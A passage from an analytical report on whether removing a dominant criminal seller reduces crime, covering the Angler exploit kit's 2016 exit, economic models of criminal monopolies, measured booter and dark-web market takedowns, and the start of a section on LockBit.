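Angler's biggest customers changed kits within days, and some left before it shut down. *Is it the End of Angler ?* (2016), a post on Kafeine's blog Malware don't need Coffee, records one group's malicious advertisements leading to Neutrino on the weekend of 4–5 June. By 6 June a gang known as GooNky had also switched to Neutrino. Kafeine was astonished, because GooNky had used only Angler for years and had even taken its January holiday when Angler's operators took theirs. Two more large groups were soon using Neutrino, and a network of hacked websites called EIтest began sending its visitors to Neutrino and RIG.

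These groups kept the websites and advertising accounts that supplied their victims. Kafeine told SecurityWeek that most of the routes to infection were still active and that the criminals had changed weapons but were "still firing". They also brought expertise. Proofpoint later found that, within a few days of GooNky's move, Neutrino contained code to exploit a browser flaw that GooNky had been using since at least April.

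On 9 June, Neutrino's seller responded to the new demand by raising the monthly price of a dedicated server from $3,500 to $7,000 and ending weekly rentals of shared servers, which had cost $880. The least a new customer could spend therefore rose about eightfold. Kafeine had seen similar moves after Paunch's arrest.

Neutrino's seller doubled the asking price to $7,000, which suggests that the loss of Angler and Nuclear had left a shortage. If criminals had simply lost interest in exploit kits, sellers would have had to cut their prices. A seller who can double them presumably has customers with no equally good alternative. But customers may not have paid the full asking price, and the seller may have preferred a few large customers to many small ones for security reasons.

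An extra $3,500 a month in rent probably made little difference to the worst offenders. It would have cost the operation that Talos studied about 0.1% of its ransom income. A small gang that rented a kit for a week at a time was much more likely to give up or find a cheaper one.

### How much of the 96% fall can the arrests explain?

The 96% figure comes from Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016), which compares the exploit-kit traffic the company observed in mid-June with the level at the beginning of April. Malwarebytes' *Neutrino EK* (2016) also reported a fall, describing activity in late June as among the lowest in a long time. It said Neutrino was picking up some of Angler's business, but at a much lower rate.

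Researchers disagree about when the fall began. Proofpoint saw Angler's traffic drop sharply from mid-May and, according to SecurityWeek, said it had declined steadily since early April. But Nick Bilogorskiy of the security firm Cyphort said Angler rose throughout 2015 and 2016 until it stopped abruptly in June, and Jérôme Segura of Malwarebytes also thought it had been at its peak. Neutrino's activity supports Proofpoint's account. *Neutrino Malvertising campaign drops Gamarue* (Gooley, 2016) reported on 25 May that Neutrino had become more active over the previous month, so some criminals were apparently moving to it before anyone had heard about the arrests.

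If Proofpoint is right, the arrests cannot have caused the first part of the decline unless the gang knew police were closing in. There is no sign that it did, and Kaspersky Lab says Lurk's members were becoming careless about hiding their identities in the gang's final months.

The fall also looks too large for Angler's disappearance to explain alone. Suppose Angler had two-thirds of the traffic in early April, as it did in the first quarter. Of every 100 attacks then, Angler would have launched 67 and all other kits 33. By mid-June, only four attacks remained for every 100 in early April, nearly all from other kits. Angler's disappearance could therefore account for at most 67 of the 96 lost attacks, even if none of its customers had switched to another kit. The other kits must have lost about 29 of their 33 attacks, even though they were gaining Angler's customers at the time.

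Angler's share may have been higher in April, because the first quarter included its January break. But even if its share was 90%, attacks by other kits would have fallen from ten to four.

Nuclear's exit explains some of the remaining fall. Proofpoint attributed another part to two major groups that seemed to be suspending their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino. They may have been frightened by the arrests, dissatisfied with Neutrino or on holiday. So much traffic comes from so few groups that a decision by one or two of them can change the total dramatically.

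The mid-June figure also described only one point in time. Angler's traffic had vanished in January and come back within weeks, and Proofpoint wondered whether the June drop was just a summer break. Still, the low level lasted into the summer. Segura told The Register that malware campaigns had slowed, which he found puzzling, and that the other kits had not matched Angler's exploits. The arrests probably explain Angler's final disappearance and perhaps some of the suspended campaigns, but it would be a mistake to credit them with the whole 96% drop.

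### Why no kit regained Angler's position

Neutrino led the market for only about three months. In June, Loeb (2016) had warned that more traffic would make it a bigger target, and around the end of August Cisco and the domain registrar GoDaddy disrupted a large advertising campaign that used the kit. On 9 September its author told a contact, "we are closed. no new rents, no extends more". By October only two campaigns still used it, according to Softpedia's *Is Neutrino shutting down or going private?* (2016). Kafeine thought it was going private like Magnitude, which by then served a single criminal group. Neutrino's owners stopped renting it to the public just when they could charge the most, so they may have decided being the market leader was too dangerous.

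RIG took over, and Loeb reported that it was delivering CryptMIC, ransomware previously delivered only through Neutrino. RIG had also added a system that let customers send different malware to different countries or types of browser. Copies of RIG appeared, along with a variant of Neutrino in South Korea and Taiwan. But Segura said that RIG was still far behind Angler. The kits that followed Angler were worse than Angler, unlike Blackhole's successor, which had improved on Blackhole.

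Browser security is a likely reason. Almost 75% of the exploits that Angler served in July 2015 attacked Adobe Flash, a plug-in for video and games, and just over 20% used a single flaw in Internet Explorer. None targeted Java, which had been the main target in Blackhole's last days. Most people who received exploits used Internet Explorer, which Biasini attributed partly to Chrome and Firefox isolating Flash from the rest of the computer or refusing to run outdated versions. When two new Flash flaws became public that July, Firefox temporarily blocked Flash. Angler's activity peaked when it added exploits for those flaws, which shows how much it depended on new flaws in one plug-in.

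Automatic updates then shortened how long each new exploit was useful. Fixing a flaw stops every kit that relies on it, so customers cannot avoid the problem by switching sellers.

The kits that survived kept attacking a shrinking group of people with old software. In May 2018 RIG began using an exploit for a new flaw in Internet Explorer's script engine, replacing one that kits had relied on since July 2016. A kit called Fallout had a recent Flash exploit in January 2019, but its seller asked only $1,300 a month, less than a fifth of Neutrino's price in June 2016. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020.

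These changes were too gradual to cause a 96% fall in ten weeks. They better explain why the market did not recover. After Blackhole, criminals still had plenty of vulnerable browsers to attack, so developers had reason to build a better kit. By 2016 building one was becoming less attractive, so an exit that might have caused a temporary dip in 2013 could have a lasting effect.

### Did ransomware fall too?

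Ransomware delivered by exploit kits almost certainly fell in June 2016. The remaining attacks were somewhat more dangerous because a larger share carried ransomware. Proofpoint estimated that about 85% of the traffic carried the ransomware CryptXXX or Cerber, while a little over 60% of Angler's infections in July 2015 had involved ransomware. Adjusted for this difference, the fall was still about 94%. Neutrino probably infected a smaller share of its targets than Angler, which would have reduced the harm further.

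Email was a separate channel, and attacks through it were interrupted only briefly. Necurs had been sending hundreds of millions of messages a day carrying Locky ransomware or Dridex, which stole banking details. Both almost stopped when Necurs went offline at the beginning of June. For about three weeks, attacks through both email and exploit kits were down, and Biasini wrote that the internet was safer. Then Necurs returned and resumed delivering Locky and Dridex. Necurs had sent the same malware before the outage, so its return doesn't show that Angler's customers had moved to email. It does mean that the 96% fall in kit traffic greatly overstates any lasting fall in ransomware.

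Some criminals later moved to attacks that needed neither a browser nor an exploit kit. Ransom Cartel, which Silnikau created in 2021, gave its participants stolen passwords and access to hacked company networks, according to The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*. They attacked at least 18 organisations. Reveton had demanded $300 to $1,000 from each victim, but Ransom Cartel looked for companies with revenues of at least $10 million. The end of Angler may not have caused that change, since extorting companies was more profitable anyway. American prosecutors allege that Silnikau and his partners continued their malicious advertising until March 2022, almost six years after Angler's last attack.

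## In theory, should removing the biggest seller reduce crime?

In economic theory, removing the biggest seller can reduce crime, increase it or barely change it. Crime falls if the remaining sellers are much worse or more expensive, and hardly changes if customers can switch to something equally good. It can rise if the biggest seller had been charging more than some would-be criminals could afford.

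### Why a monopoly might mean less crime

The economist James Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, argued that police can benefit from some monopoly in crime. A monopolist limits supply to charge more. This hurts its customers, but if the product harms other people, those people are better off when less of it is sold. Breaking up the monopoly lets prices fall and sales rise. Buchanan also thought that police could watch a few large groups with fewer resources than many small ones. His essay appeared in a 1973 book under the title "A Defense of Organized Crime?".

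The same reasoning applies to legal products that injure bystanders. *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads* (Hemel, 2017) discusses the merger of the brewers Anheuser-Busch InBev and SABMiller. The US Justice Department made them sell SABMiller's American business to keep beer cheap, even though cheap alcohol leads to more car crashes and sexual assaults. Hemel tentatively concludes that regulators should sometimes let makers of harmful products merge if taxing those products is politically impossible.

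Thomas Schelling, in *Crime and Economics*, warned that the alternative to organised crime may be "disorganized crime". A hijacker working alone might kill a truck driver to get rid of a witness. A criminal monopoly has a reason to stop him, because public outrage brings more police. Schelling also thought that a large illegal abortion business would injure fewer women than small ones, since it would have a reputation to protect. But those women are the business's customers, whereas an exploit kit's victims are not, so a kit author who protects his reputation by making the kit work better does more harm.

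### A worked example

Suppose that criminals rent an attack service, that each sale causes the same harm, and that

price = 100 − quantity sold.

Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 adds one sale. Each sale costs 20 to supply. Hemel's beer example uses the same figures divided by ten.

A monopolist that sells Q units makes a profit of

(100 − Q − 20) × Q = 80Q − Q².

The monopolist's profit is highest, at 1,600, when Q is 40 and the price is 60. To sell a 41st unit, the monopolist would have to cut the price to 59 for everyone, and its profit would fall to 1,599.

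Now suppose that police remove the monopolist and three equal rivals take its place, each choosing how much to sell given what the others sell. Economists call this Cournot competition. If two of them sell 20 each, the third makes a profit of (40 − q) × q from selling q units, so it does best by selling 20 too, and none of the three has a reason to change. Together they sell 60 at a price of 40, and crime has risen by half. The three sell more in total than the monopolist did because each seller that adds a customer lowers the price for all three but loses money only on its own sales.

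For n equal sellers with a unit cost of c, the general result is

total sold = n × (100 − c) ÷ (n + 1).

Three successors therefore sell less than the monopolist's 40 only if their unit cost exceeds about 46.7, more than double the monopolist's. Two successors sell less than 40 only if their unit cost exceeds 40. A single successor would sell exactly 40 at the monopolist's unit cost and less at any higher cost.

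The result changes if customers can get an equally good substitute for 30. The monopolist can no longer charge 60, so it matches the substitute's price and sells 70 units. After the takedown, customers buy 70 units of the substitute at the same price. Three successors with a unit cost of 20 would also have to match that price, so total sales would still be 70 units. If the substitute cost 70, the monopolist could ignore it and go on selling 40 units. Removing the monopolist would then reduce sales to 30 units, provided no successor appeared.

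Schelling argues that no criminal organisation could control the sale of cigarettes to minors, because every 21-year-old could supply them. In this extreme case, there are so many substitutes that arresting the largest supplier would achieve nothing. Substitutes could matter just as much for AI misuse services if customers can get similar help from models they run themselves.

### Most leaders have competitors

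Blackhole and Angler led their markets but always had competitors, so the example can include rivals from the start. If the leader has a unit cost of 20 and three rivals each have a unit cost of 40, the leader sells 28 and each rival sells 8, giving the leader 54% of a market of 52. Without the leader, each rival sells 15, for a total of 45. The rivals replace 21 of the leader's 28 sales, so crime falls by only 13%.

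Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, instead assume a market with so many sellers that none can influence the price. The price then depends on the marginal sellers, who only just find it worthwhile to stay in business. If ordinary sellers can serve any number of customers at a cost of 20 each, the price will be 20 whether or not a larger seller can do it for 10. Removing the larger seller takes away its profit but leaves total sales unchanged. Becker and colleagues conclude that heavy enforcement against big, efficient producers may be a wasteful way to reduce consumption, and that police should concentrate on smaller, younger and weaker ones.

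| Before removal | Sales and price | After removal | Sales and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, unit cost 20 | 40 at 60 | One successor, unit cost 20 | 40 at 60 |
| Monopolist, unit cost 20 | 40 at 60 | Three successors, unit cost 20 | 60 at 40 |
| Monopolist, unit cost 20 | 40 at 60 | Three successors, unit cost 50 | 37.5 at 62.5 |
| Monopolist facing a substitute at 30 | 70 at 30 | Substitute only | 70 at 30 |
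| Leader (cost 20) and three rivals (cost 40) | 52 at 48 | The three rivals | 45 at 55 |
| Many sellers (cost 20) and a larger one (cost 10) | 80 at 20 | The many sellers | 80 at 20 |

Prices after a takedown are a rough test of which case applies. They should fall under Buchanan's effect, as new sellers compete, and rise if the leader's rivals are struggling to replace it. Neutrino's price rose when Angler vanished, which is evidence that removing Angler didn't set off the kind of competition Buchanan had in mind, at least at first.

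There are also general reasons to doubt that criminal monopolies are common. Peter Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* draws on an earlier study of illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s, where most of the businesses were small and many were short-lived. One group tried to fix prices in sports bookmaking but failed because it could not find and coerce all the bookmakers its customers could use. Reuter argues that illegality keeps businesses small because they cannot enforce contracts in court, police can seize their assets, and any employee might inform on the boss for a lighter penalty.

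These pressures are weaker for software. An exploit-kit author needs few employees, and writing an update costs the same however many customers use it. Reuter notes that when the cost of each additional unit keeps falling, one firm can capture the whole market. This helps explain why one kit so often dominated. But the seller of a dominant kit could not charge whatever they liked if customers could easily rent another.

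Paunch could also charge high prices without turning poorer customers away, because he rented Cool to a couple of rich gangs for many times the price of Blackhole. Hemel points out that a monopolist able to charge every customer the most they would pay has no reason to restrict sales. In the worked example, it would sell 80, as many as a fully competitive market. Cool was a better product than Blackhole, so the two prices are only partly an example of this. But the more closely a leader matches its prices to its customers' budgets, the less sales can rise after it is removed.

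### How good would the successors have to be?

Buchanan's result also requires several sellers to replace the monopolist, and whether they do depends on what it costs to start. In the example, three successors each earn 400 before development costs. With a fourth, each would earn 256. If developing and updating a kit costs 300 per period, three sellers can stay in business but four cannot. At 1,000, even two sellers would lose money, so a single new monopolist would take over and sales would return to 40. Above 1,600, nobody would replace the old monopolist.

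Buchanan's argument has a problem. If three sellers can afford to enter after the takedown, they should have been able to enter before it, unless the monopolist was keeping them out with something that disappeared along with it, such as customer loyalty, threats or exclusive access to exploits. J.P. Morgan's exploit budget may have given Paunch an advantage of this kind, but it did not stop other kits from operating.

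The example also assumes that the successors are as good as the monopolist from their first day. Real successors usually start at a disadvantage, and the formula shows how large it has to be to bring sales below 40. Three successors' total sales equal three-quarters of the gap between the most any customer would pay, 100, and their unit cost. The gap therefore has to shrink by more than a third, from 80 to less than 53.3. It shrinks if the service becomes less valuable to customers or more expensive to supply.

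Removing the leading seller may not reduce crime even if its successors sell much worse kits. Suppose that customers are paying for infections and that the successors' kits infect half as many computers for the same money. Each infection then costs 40 to supply instead of 20, and three successors together supply 45 infections, still more than the monopolist's 40. Their kits would have to be less than 43% as effective as the monopolist's to bring the total below 40. A gap as wide as the one between Angler's and Blackhole's reported success rates would be large enough.

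Distrust also reduces sales. A customer who pays an unknown seller and gets nothing cannot sue, and the seller may be a police officer. If customers see a one-in-four risk of getting nothing, they will pay a quarter less, and three honest successors will sell 55 instead of 60. Distrust may also help one of them become the new leader. In Gallo and colleagues' experimental markets, the biggest seller had a larger share when deliveries were unreliable.

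Backhaus's main objection to Buchanan, in *Defending organized crime?* (1979), was economies of scale. A large syndicate can enforce agreements among criminals more cheaply than small groups can, and the lower costs are likely to increase crime. In the worked example, a monopolist with no costs would sell 50, and three successors would together sell less if their unit cost exceeded 33.3. Hemel replies that the resources criminals use up are also a cost to society, so cheaper crime is not all loss. That is a fair point about total welfare, but the savings don't help the victims.

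An arrest frightens both sellers and customers. Sellers spend more on hiding, and customers worry about what police found in the arrested seller's records, as Blackhole's customers did. In the worked example, if fear added 10 to the successors' costs and took 17 off what every customer would pay, three successors would sell slightly less than the monopolist had. But when fear drives up prices, it also increases the profits of anyone still willing to sell. Becker and colleagues make this point about drug smugglers, who earn more when punishments get harsher if they avoid being caught.

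A delay before the successors appear can matter more than any of these handicaps. Suppose three equal successors need four months to get started and nobody sells anything in the meantime. The monopolist would have sold 480 over the year, at 40 a month. Together, the successors sell 60 a month for eight months, which is also 480. Victims are no better off by the end of the first year and are worse off after that, unless police act again. With Blackhole there was hardly any delay, because rival kits were already for rent.

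Removing the leader could either speed up or slow down the development of new attack methods. A leader can spread the cost of research over more customers. The $100,000 that J.P. Morgan budgeted for exploits comes to $100 each for 1,000 customers but $1,000 each for 100, so smaller sellers might buy fewer exploits. On the other hand, the chance to become the next monopolist attracts investment. Hemel found that research hasn't settled whether concentrated markets innovate more. The evidence from exploit kits is also mixed, since quality rose after Blackhole disappeared and fell after Angler did.

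Buchanan's point about surveillance is one reason to leave a leading seller in place. Investigators who know one large service well can lose track of its customers when those customers scatter among several services. Cisco's trouble tracking Sweet Orange suggests that this loss of visibility can be substantial.

### What drug markets add

There is much more evidence on drug markets than on exploit kits, though little of it directly tests whether removing the biggest seller reduces crime. Becker and colleagues focus on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Estimates for illegal drugs vary considerably but centre on about one-half. If enforcement raises the price by 10%, people buy about 5% less but spend about 4.5% more in total. In a competitive market, the extra money pays for more smuggling, concealment and risk, so enforcement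 can draw resources into the drug trade even while it reduces consumption.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the same estimate, an elasticity of one-half, contradicts the idea of a pure drug monopoly, which is Buchanan's starting point. A monopolist facing such unresponsive customers could raise its price, sell less and earn more, so it would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive. At the monopolist's price in the worked example, the elasticity is 1.5. If Becker and colleagues are right, removing a drug lord is unlikely to increase consumption as Buchanan feared, but is also unlikely to reduce it much.

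Mexico tested the removal of leaders on a large scale when its government began an aggressive campaign in 2006 to capture the heads of drug-trafficking organisations. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, by Calderón, Robles and colleagues, found that arresting or killing leaders and their lieutenants increased both cartel-related violence and homicides among civilians. *Kingpin approaches to fighting crime and community violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2018) used monthly homicide data and the different dates of the captures to separate their effect from other trends. The homicide rate rose sharply and stayed high where police caught a leader, and rose by less in other places where his organisation operated. The Cato Institute's *Does Capturing Drug Kingpins Reduce Violence?* cites an 80% increase in the municipality of the capture.

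The details are less settled. The Mexico Violence Resource Project's *Kingpin Strategy* reports that killing a leader leads to more violence than arresting him, and that removing mid-level leaders may briefly reduce violence. The finding about mid-level leaders fits poorly with what Calderón and colleagues found about lieutenants. *Kingpin Strategy* also reports that once the organisations have broken up enough, further fragmentation may stop adding to the violence.

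These studies count murders, which are a poor guide to how much a criminal market sells. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* lists four ways removing a leader can cause violence. Would-be successors fight each other, rival cartels attack, low-level members start preying on local people, and the organisation retaliates against the government. All four can happen without any change in the quantity of drugs sold. On drug sales, the article reports only an early judgement that the killing of the Mexican cartel leader known as El Mencho was unlikely to disrupt the flow of cocaine.

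The violence itself should not carry over to exploit kits. Cartels fight for territory and smuggling routes, while kit authors compete for customers who can easily switch sellers. Even theories of organised crime in which territory matters little often assume that criminals use force. *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa, 1997) models a mafia that charges small criminals for permission to operate and destroys the businesses of those who refuse. Tougher policing can then lead the mafia to destroy more businesses, because fewer small criminals are willing to pay. A kit author who loses a customer to a rival has no obvious way to punish the customer or the rival.

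Other differences affect supply. A cartel can keep moving cocaine after losing its leader because the routes, the stock and most of the staff are still there. An exploit kit may depend on one programmer's daily updates, so arresting him can ruin the product within weeks. This makes a kit much easier to destroy than a cartel, but the lost supply is also easier to replace. A rival cartel has to grow, ship and distribute every extra kilogram, while a rival kit can take on new customers for little more than the cost of extra servers. The surviving sellers can therefore expand quickly, as Becker and colleagues assume when they argue that removing a large producer achieves little.

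Unlike drug users, who buy for themselves, exploit-kit customers are in business and will rent a kit only if it is profitable. A higher price or a lower success rate should put off small operators much more than rich ransomware gangs. Those who stop renting can turn to email instead, so a higher price could sharply reduce demand for exploit kits without much reducing demand for victims.

### When removal should reduce harm

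The quality of the substitutes matters most, because if one is good enough, the number of remaining sellers is irrelevant. Removing the leader can reduce harm only if customers' next-best option costs more than they were actually paying or works less well than the leader's service. Substitutes include rival sellers, old copies of the leader's software, and other kinds of crime.

Removal should work best when the leader's competitors are clearly worse and cannot improve quickly. The leader's customers then have to pay more or accept a worse product, and some give up. Removal should work badly, and could backfire, when a single seller had been keeping prices high and several equally good ones are ready to enter. High development costs and continued pressure on successors reduce that danger. Without either, a takedown may only delay crime, though the delay can still be worthwhile if victims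 can use it to fix the flaws that the attacks exploit.

By these standards, Angler was a better target than Blackhole, because its rivals were inferior and because improvements in browser security discouraged anyone from building a replacement.

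## What do the best-measured takedowns show?

In theory, the effect of a takedown depends mainly on how good the substitutes are, but exploit-kit data are too patchy to show how many customers found a substitute. There is much better evidence on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a month of unlimited attacks costs around $20. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents off an online game or disrupt an exam at school. Police have seized booters in large batches several times since 2018, and researchers have counted attacks before and after.

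### Counting attacks without relying on the sellers

Many booter attacks work by reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured computers and forges the victim's address as the sender. Those computers, called reflectors, send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoys that look like reflectors and log each request, including the victim's address, without passing on the flood. The decoys usually can't identify the booter, but they log its requests anyway, so a customer who switches to another booter stays in the count. Cisco's count, by contrast, lost exploit-kit customers who moved to a kit that Cisco couldn't recognise.

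The decoys miss some attacks. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared its decoys' records with the logs of a booter called Webstresser. The decoys had recorded 97% of Webstresser's attacks through three common protocols, but only a third of all its probable reflection attacks. They also can't detect attacks that go straight from a botnet to the victim.

About three-quarters of booters advertise a running total of their attacks, which researchers record every week as a second count. A few sellers clearly inflated their totals, but Collier and colleagues tested the ten most active booters and found the kind of variation they would expect from genuine data. The totals also fell at the same times as the decoy counts. APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023) reports that booters' figures were consistent with independent network data.

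### How an interrupted time series works

Comparing the week before a takedown with the week after can be misleading, because attacks follow the school holidays and may already be rising or falling. Researchers therefore use an interrupted time series, which estimates how many attacks there would have been without the takedown. A simple version is

log(expected weekly attacks) = a + b × week number + seasonal adjustment + c × T,

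where T is 1 in the weeks when the takedown may have had an effect and 0 in all other weeks. The researchers find the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. During the takedown period, attacks are e^c times the number the model would otherwise expect.

Collier and colleagues estimated c at −0.393 for an FBI operation in December 2018. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% below the expected level. Their estimate of b was 0.010, which means attacks were growing by about 1% a week. A count that stayed level for ten weeks would therefore have ended almost 10% below the trend.

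The method can't separate two causes that act at the same time. This is especially a problem for booters, because police often act just before Christmas, when attack numbers may change anyway. Researchers also have to decide which weeks to count as affected. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks were well below the number their model predicted, then matched those periods to known events. They had more than a dozen police actions and court cases to choose from in under three years, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

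### The takedowns of 2018

The closure of Webstresser in April 2018 came closest to removing a single leading booter. Webstresser was about as big as the largest booter operating a year later, and several smaller booters that bought their attacks from it seem to have failed when it closed. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell by 21%, but the drop began two weeks after the closure and lasted three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, apparently in revenge.

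In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests, closing two of the three biggest booters. Attacks stayed 32% below the expected level for ten weeks, although Vu and colleagues later put the effect at about six weeks. The third big booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began growing again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

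The 32% figure may overstate the effect of the FBI's operation. According to the same model, attacks had already been 40% below the expected level for the eight weeks before it. Collier and colleagues link that slump to the sentencing of a creator of the Mirai botnet and to other police actions. If the slump had another cause, it may simply have continued into the new year. But the attack totals reported by the booters themselves also dropped sharply after the seizures, which is hard to explain if the operation had no effect.

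Differences between countries are further evidence that takedowns matter. After the December operation, attacks on the United States fell by 49%, but there was no clear change in France, where many customers use French-language booters.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found less benefit from the same operation, using traffic data from two internet providers and an exchange point where networks connect. At the exchange, requests to one type of reflector fell by more than three-quarters, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. The reflectors were still online, so other attackers could use them.

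The study's count of victims included only attacks of more than one gigabit per second from more than ten reflectors, so it would have missed many small attacks on home users. The data also covered just four months, which is too short to adjust for seasonal changes. Still, the study suggests that decoys may overstate how much victims benefit, because they record requests to reflectors.

### December 2022: half the booters in one day

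On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. Vu and colleagues had helped the police monitor and rank the booters. They also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which let them count visitors.

Twenty-three of the 48 seized booters never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under almost the same name, but few of their customers followed. The seized sites had been getting 20,000–25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later the replacements together got about 5,000. Vu and colleagues estimate that traffic fell by 80–90%.

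Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell by 20–40% worldwide and recovered within about six weeks. The table gives the approximate weekly counts behind that range and the adjusted changes, calculated from their published values of c. Changes in brackets are small or uncertain enough to be due to chance.

| Source of data | Weekly attacks before and after | Adjusted change, December 2022 | Adjusted change, Christmas 2021 (no takedown) | Adjusted change, May 2023 |
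|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% | (+27%) |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | (+24%) | (−33%) |
| NETSCOUT, a security company: UDP attacks, which include reflection | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% | (+3%) |
| NETSCOUT: TCP attacks, which are mostly direct | 300,000 to 240,000 | (−1%) | −20% | (+3%) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | (−9%) | (0%) |

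The decoys, which detect only reflection attacks, recorded by far the largest falls. TCP attacks made up three-quarters of NETSCOUT's count and barely changed after adjustment. Booters rely heavily on reflection, so the pattern is consistent with takedowns that disrupted booters but did much less to reduce denial-of-service attacks overall.

A more serious problem is that two of the four data sources recorded about as large a fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as at Christmas 2022. The data cover only these two Christmases, and the model treats both as special events, so there is little evidence of what a normal Christmas looks like. However, AmpPot's count and the booters' own totals fell significantly only in 2022, when NETSCOUT's count of UDP attacks also reached its lowest level. The takedown probably reduced attacks, but Vu and colleagues rightly treat their estimate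 as an upper bound.

The booters' totals are also suspiciously large, so the change in them is more credible than their level. APNIC puts even the largest booters at thousands of attacks a day. If all 207 booters in the data had carried out 10,000 a day, they would have reached about 14 million a week, far short of 55 million.

Even at the top of the range, a 40% fall for six weeks would prevent less than 5% of a year's attacks.

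The returning booters had lost most of their visitors, so other sellers or methods must have supplied most of the recovery. At least a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived and kept growing at about their previous rate. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to scattered smaller services. This is an inference from the totals, because no one tracked individual customers from a seized booter to a new one.

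The two biggest booters survived, so the operation removed many sellers but not the market leaders. The police had left out one booter because test attacks failed and another because its hosting and domains were outside the United States, but Vu and colleagues don't say whether these were the two biggest.

### Why the second wave did less

On 5 May 2023 police seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and none of the four data sources shows a clear fall in attacks. AmpPot's data show a 33% fall, but the true change could be anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. The booters' own totals fluctuate less and make a fall of more than about 9% unlikely.

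By the second wave, there was much less traffic to disrupt. Nine of the 11 booters had already lost domains in December, and the sites that returned after the first wave had only a fraction of their old traffic. The second wave cut that traffic by 70%, but it recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the remaining customers were a smaller, more committed group.

By the second wave, in May, the operators were also more committed and better prepared. About half of the booters seized in December had given up, and one of them soon advertised its source code for sale. The nine that police seized both times had all come back once already. In May they typically had a replacement site running within an hour of registering its domain, while returning booters had taken about eight hours in December. Some had also moved away from American companies. The share of domains registered in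 the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

The season may also explain part of the difference. If Christmas caused some of December's fall, the first wave was less effective than it appears, and the gap between the two waves is smaller.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2025

Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign against booters, has continued. In May 2025 police arrested four people and American agencies seized nine domains, according to ASIS International. A larger action in April 2026 took down 53 domains and led to four arrests and 25 search warrants. Police also obtained databases with over 3 million user accounts and sent more than 75,000 warnings, Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had lost another domain in 2022 and still advertised itself as the "longest-running"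 booter (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

Researchers don't appear to have published an interrupted time series for any of these actions. The available totals suggest that denial-of-service attacks have not declined. NETSCOUT's *Digital Aftershocks* (2025) reports more than 8 million attacks in the first half of 2025, and its *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) reports about 8.1 million in the second half. Its *Attacks on Demand* reports more than 9.1 million in the first half of 2026, which includes the April action. But half-yearly totals could easily hide a short-lived effect. A 30% drop lasting six weeks would lower the half-year total by only about 7%.

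DigiCert, a company that protects websites, detected 89% fewer attacks in 2025 than in 2024 and partly credited PowerOFF. But it had also adjusted its alert thresholds, which probably explains most of the drop, since NETSCOUT saw nothing close to an 89% fall.

### AlphaBay and Hansa

In early July 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, the leading online drug market, without announcing that it was responsible. Many users fled to a smaller market called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran it for 27 days, collecting messages and addresses, then closed it and revealed what they had done. They wanted traders to fear that any other market might be a trap too.

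It did change how some sellers behaved. van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next leader, that summer. About half had come from AlphaBay alone and only 2% from Hansa alone, but Hansa was far smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have turned up on Dream Market in any case. Another 40% had no traceable past, which suggests that some had abandoned their names and reputations to start again, though some may have been new to the trade.

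Total weekly sales across the drug markets still returned to their previous level in less than a month, according to researchers writing on a University of Sydney website (2017), who estimated sales from buyers' reviews. The timing is approximate because buyers often post reviews days or weeks after a purchase.

Bitcoin payments are a more direct measure of trade. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examined 24 closures, some caused by police raids and others by administrators who ran off with the money. Total trade took an average of nine days to recover, and half of the recoveries took three days or less.

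The users who moved to another market had typically traded about ten times as much as those who didn't, so closures mostly drove away people who contributed little to total sales. About two-thirds of the users who moved chose the same market, usually the biggest one left. Buyers and sellers need to find each other, so they have a reason to move to the same place. Global Initiative reported that after another drug market, Archetyp, went offline in June 2025, sellers regrouped faster and on a larger scale than after earlier closures.

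### LockBit

LockBit rented ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept 80% of the ransoms. It was behind 25–33% of ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro. In February 2024, British, American and other police disrupted its network in Operation Cronos. During the operation, they obtained more than 7,000 decryption keys, which can unlock victims' files.

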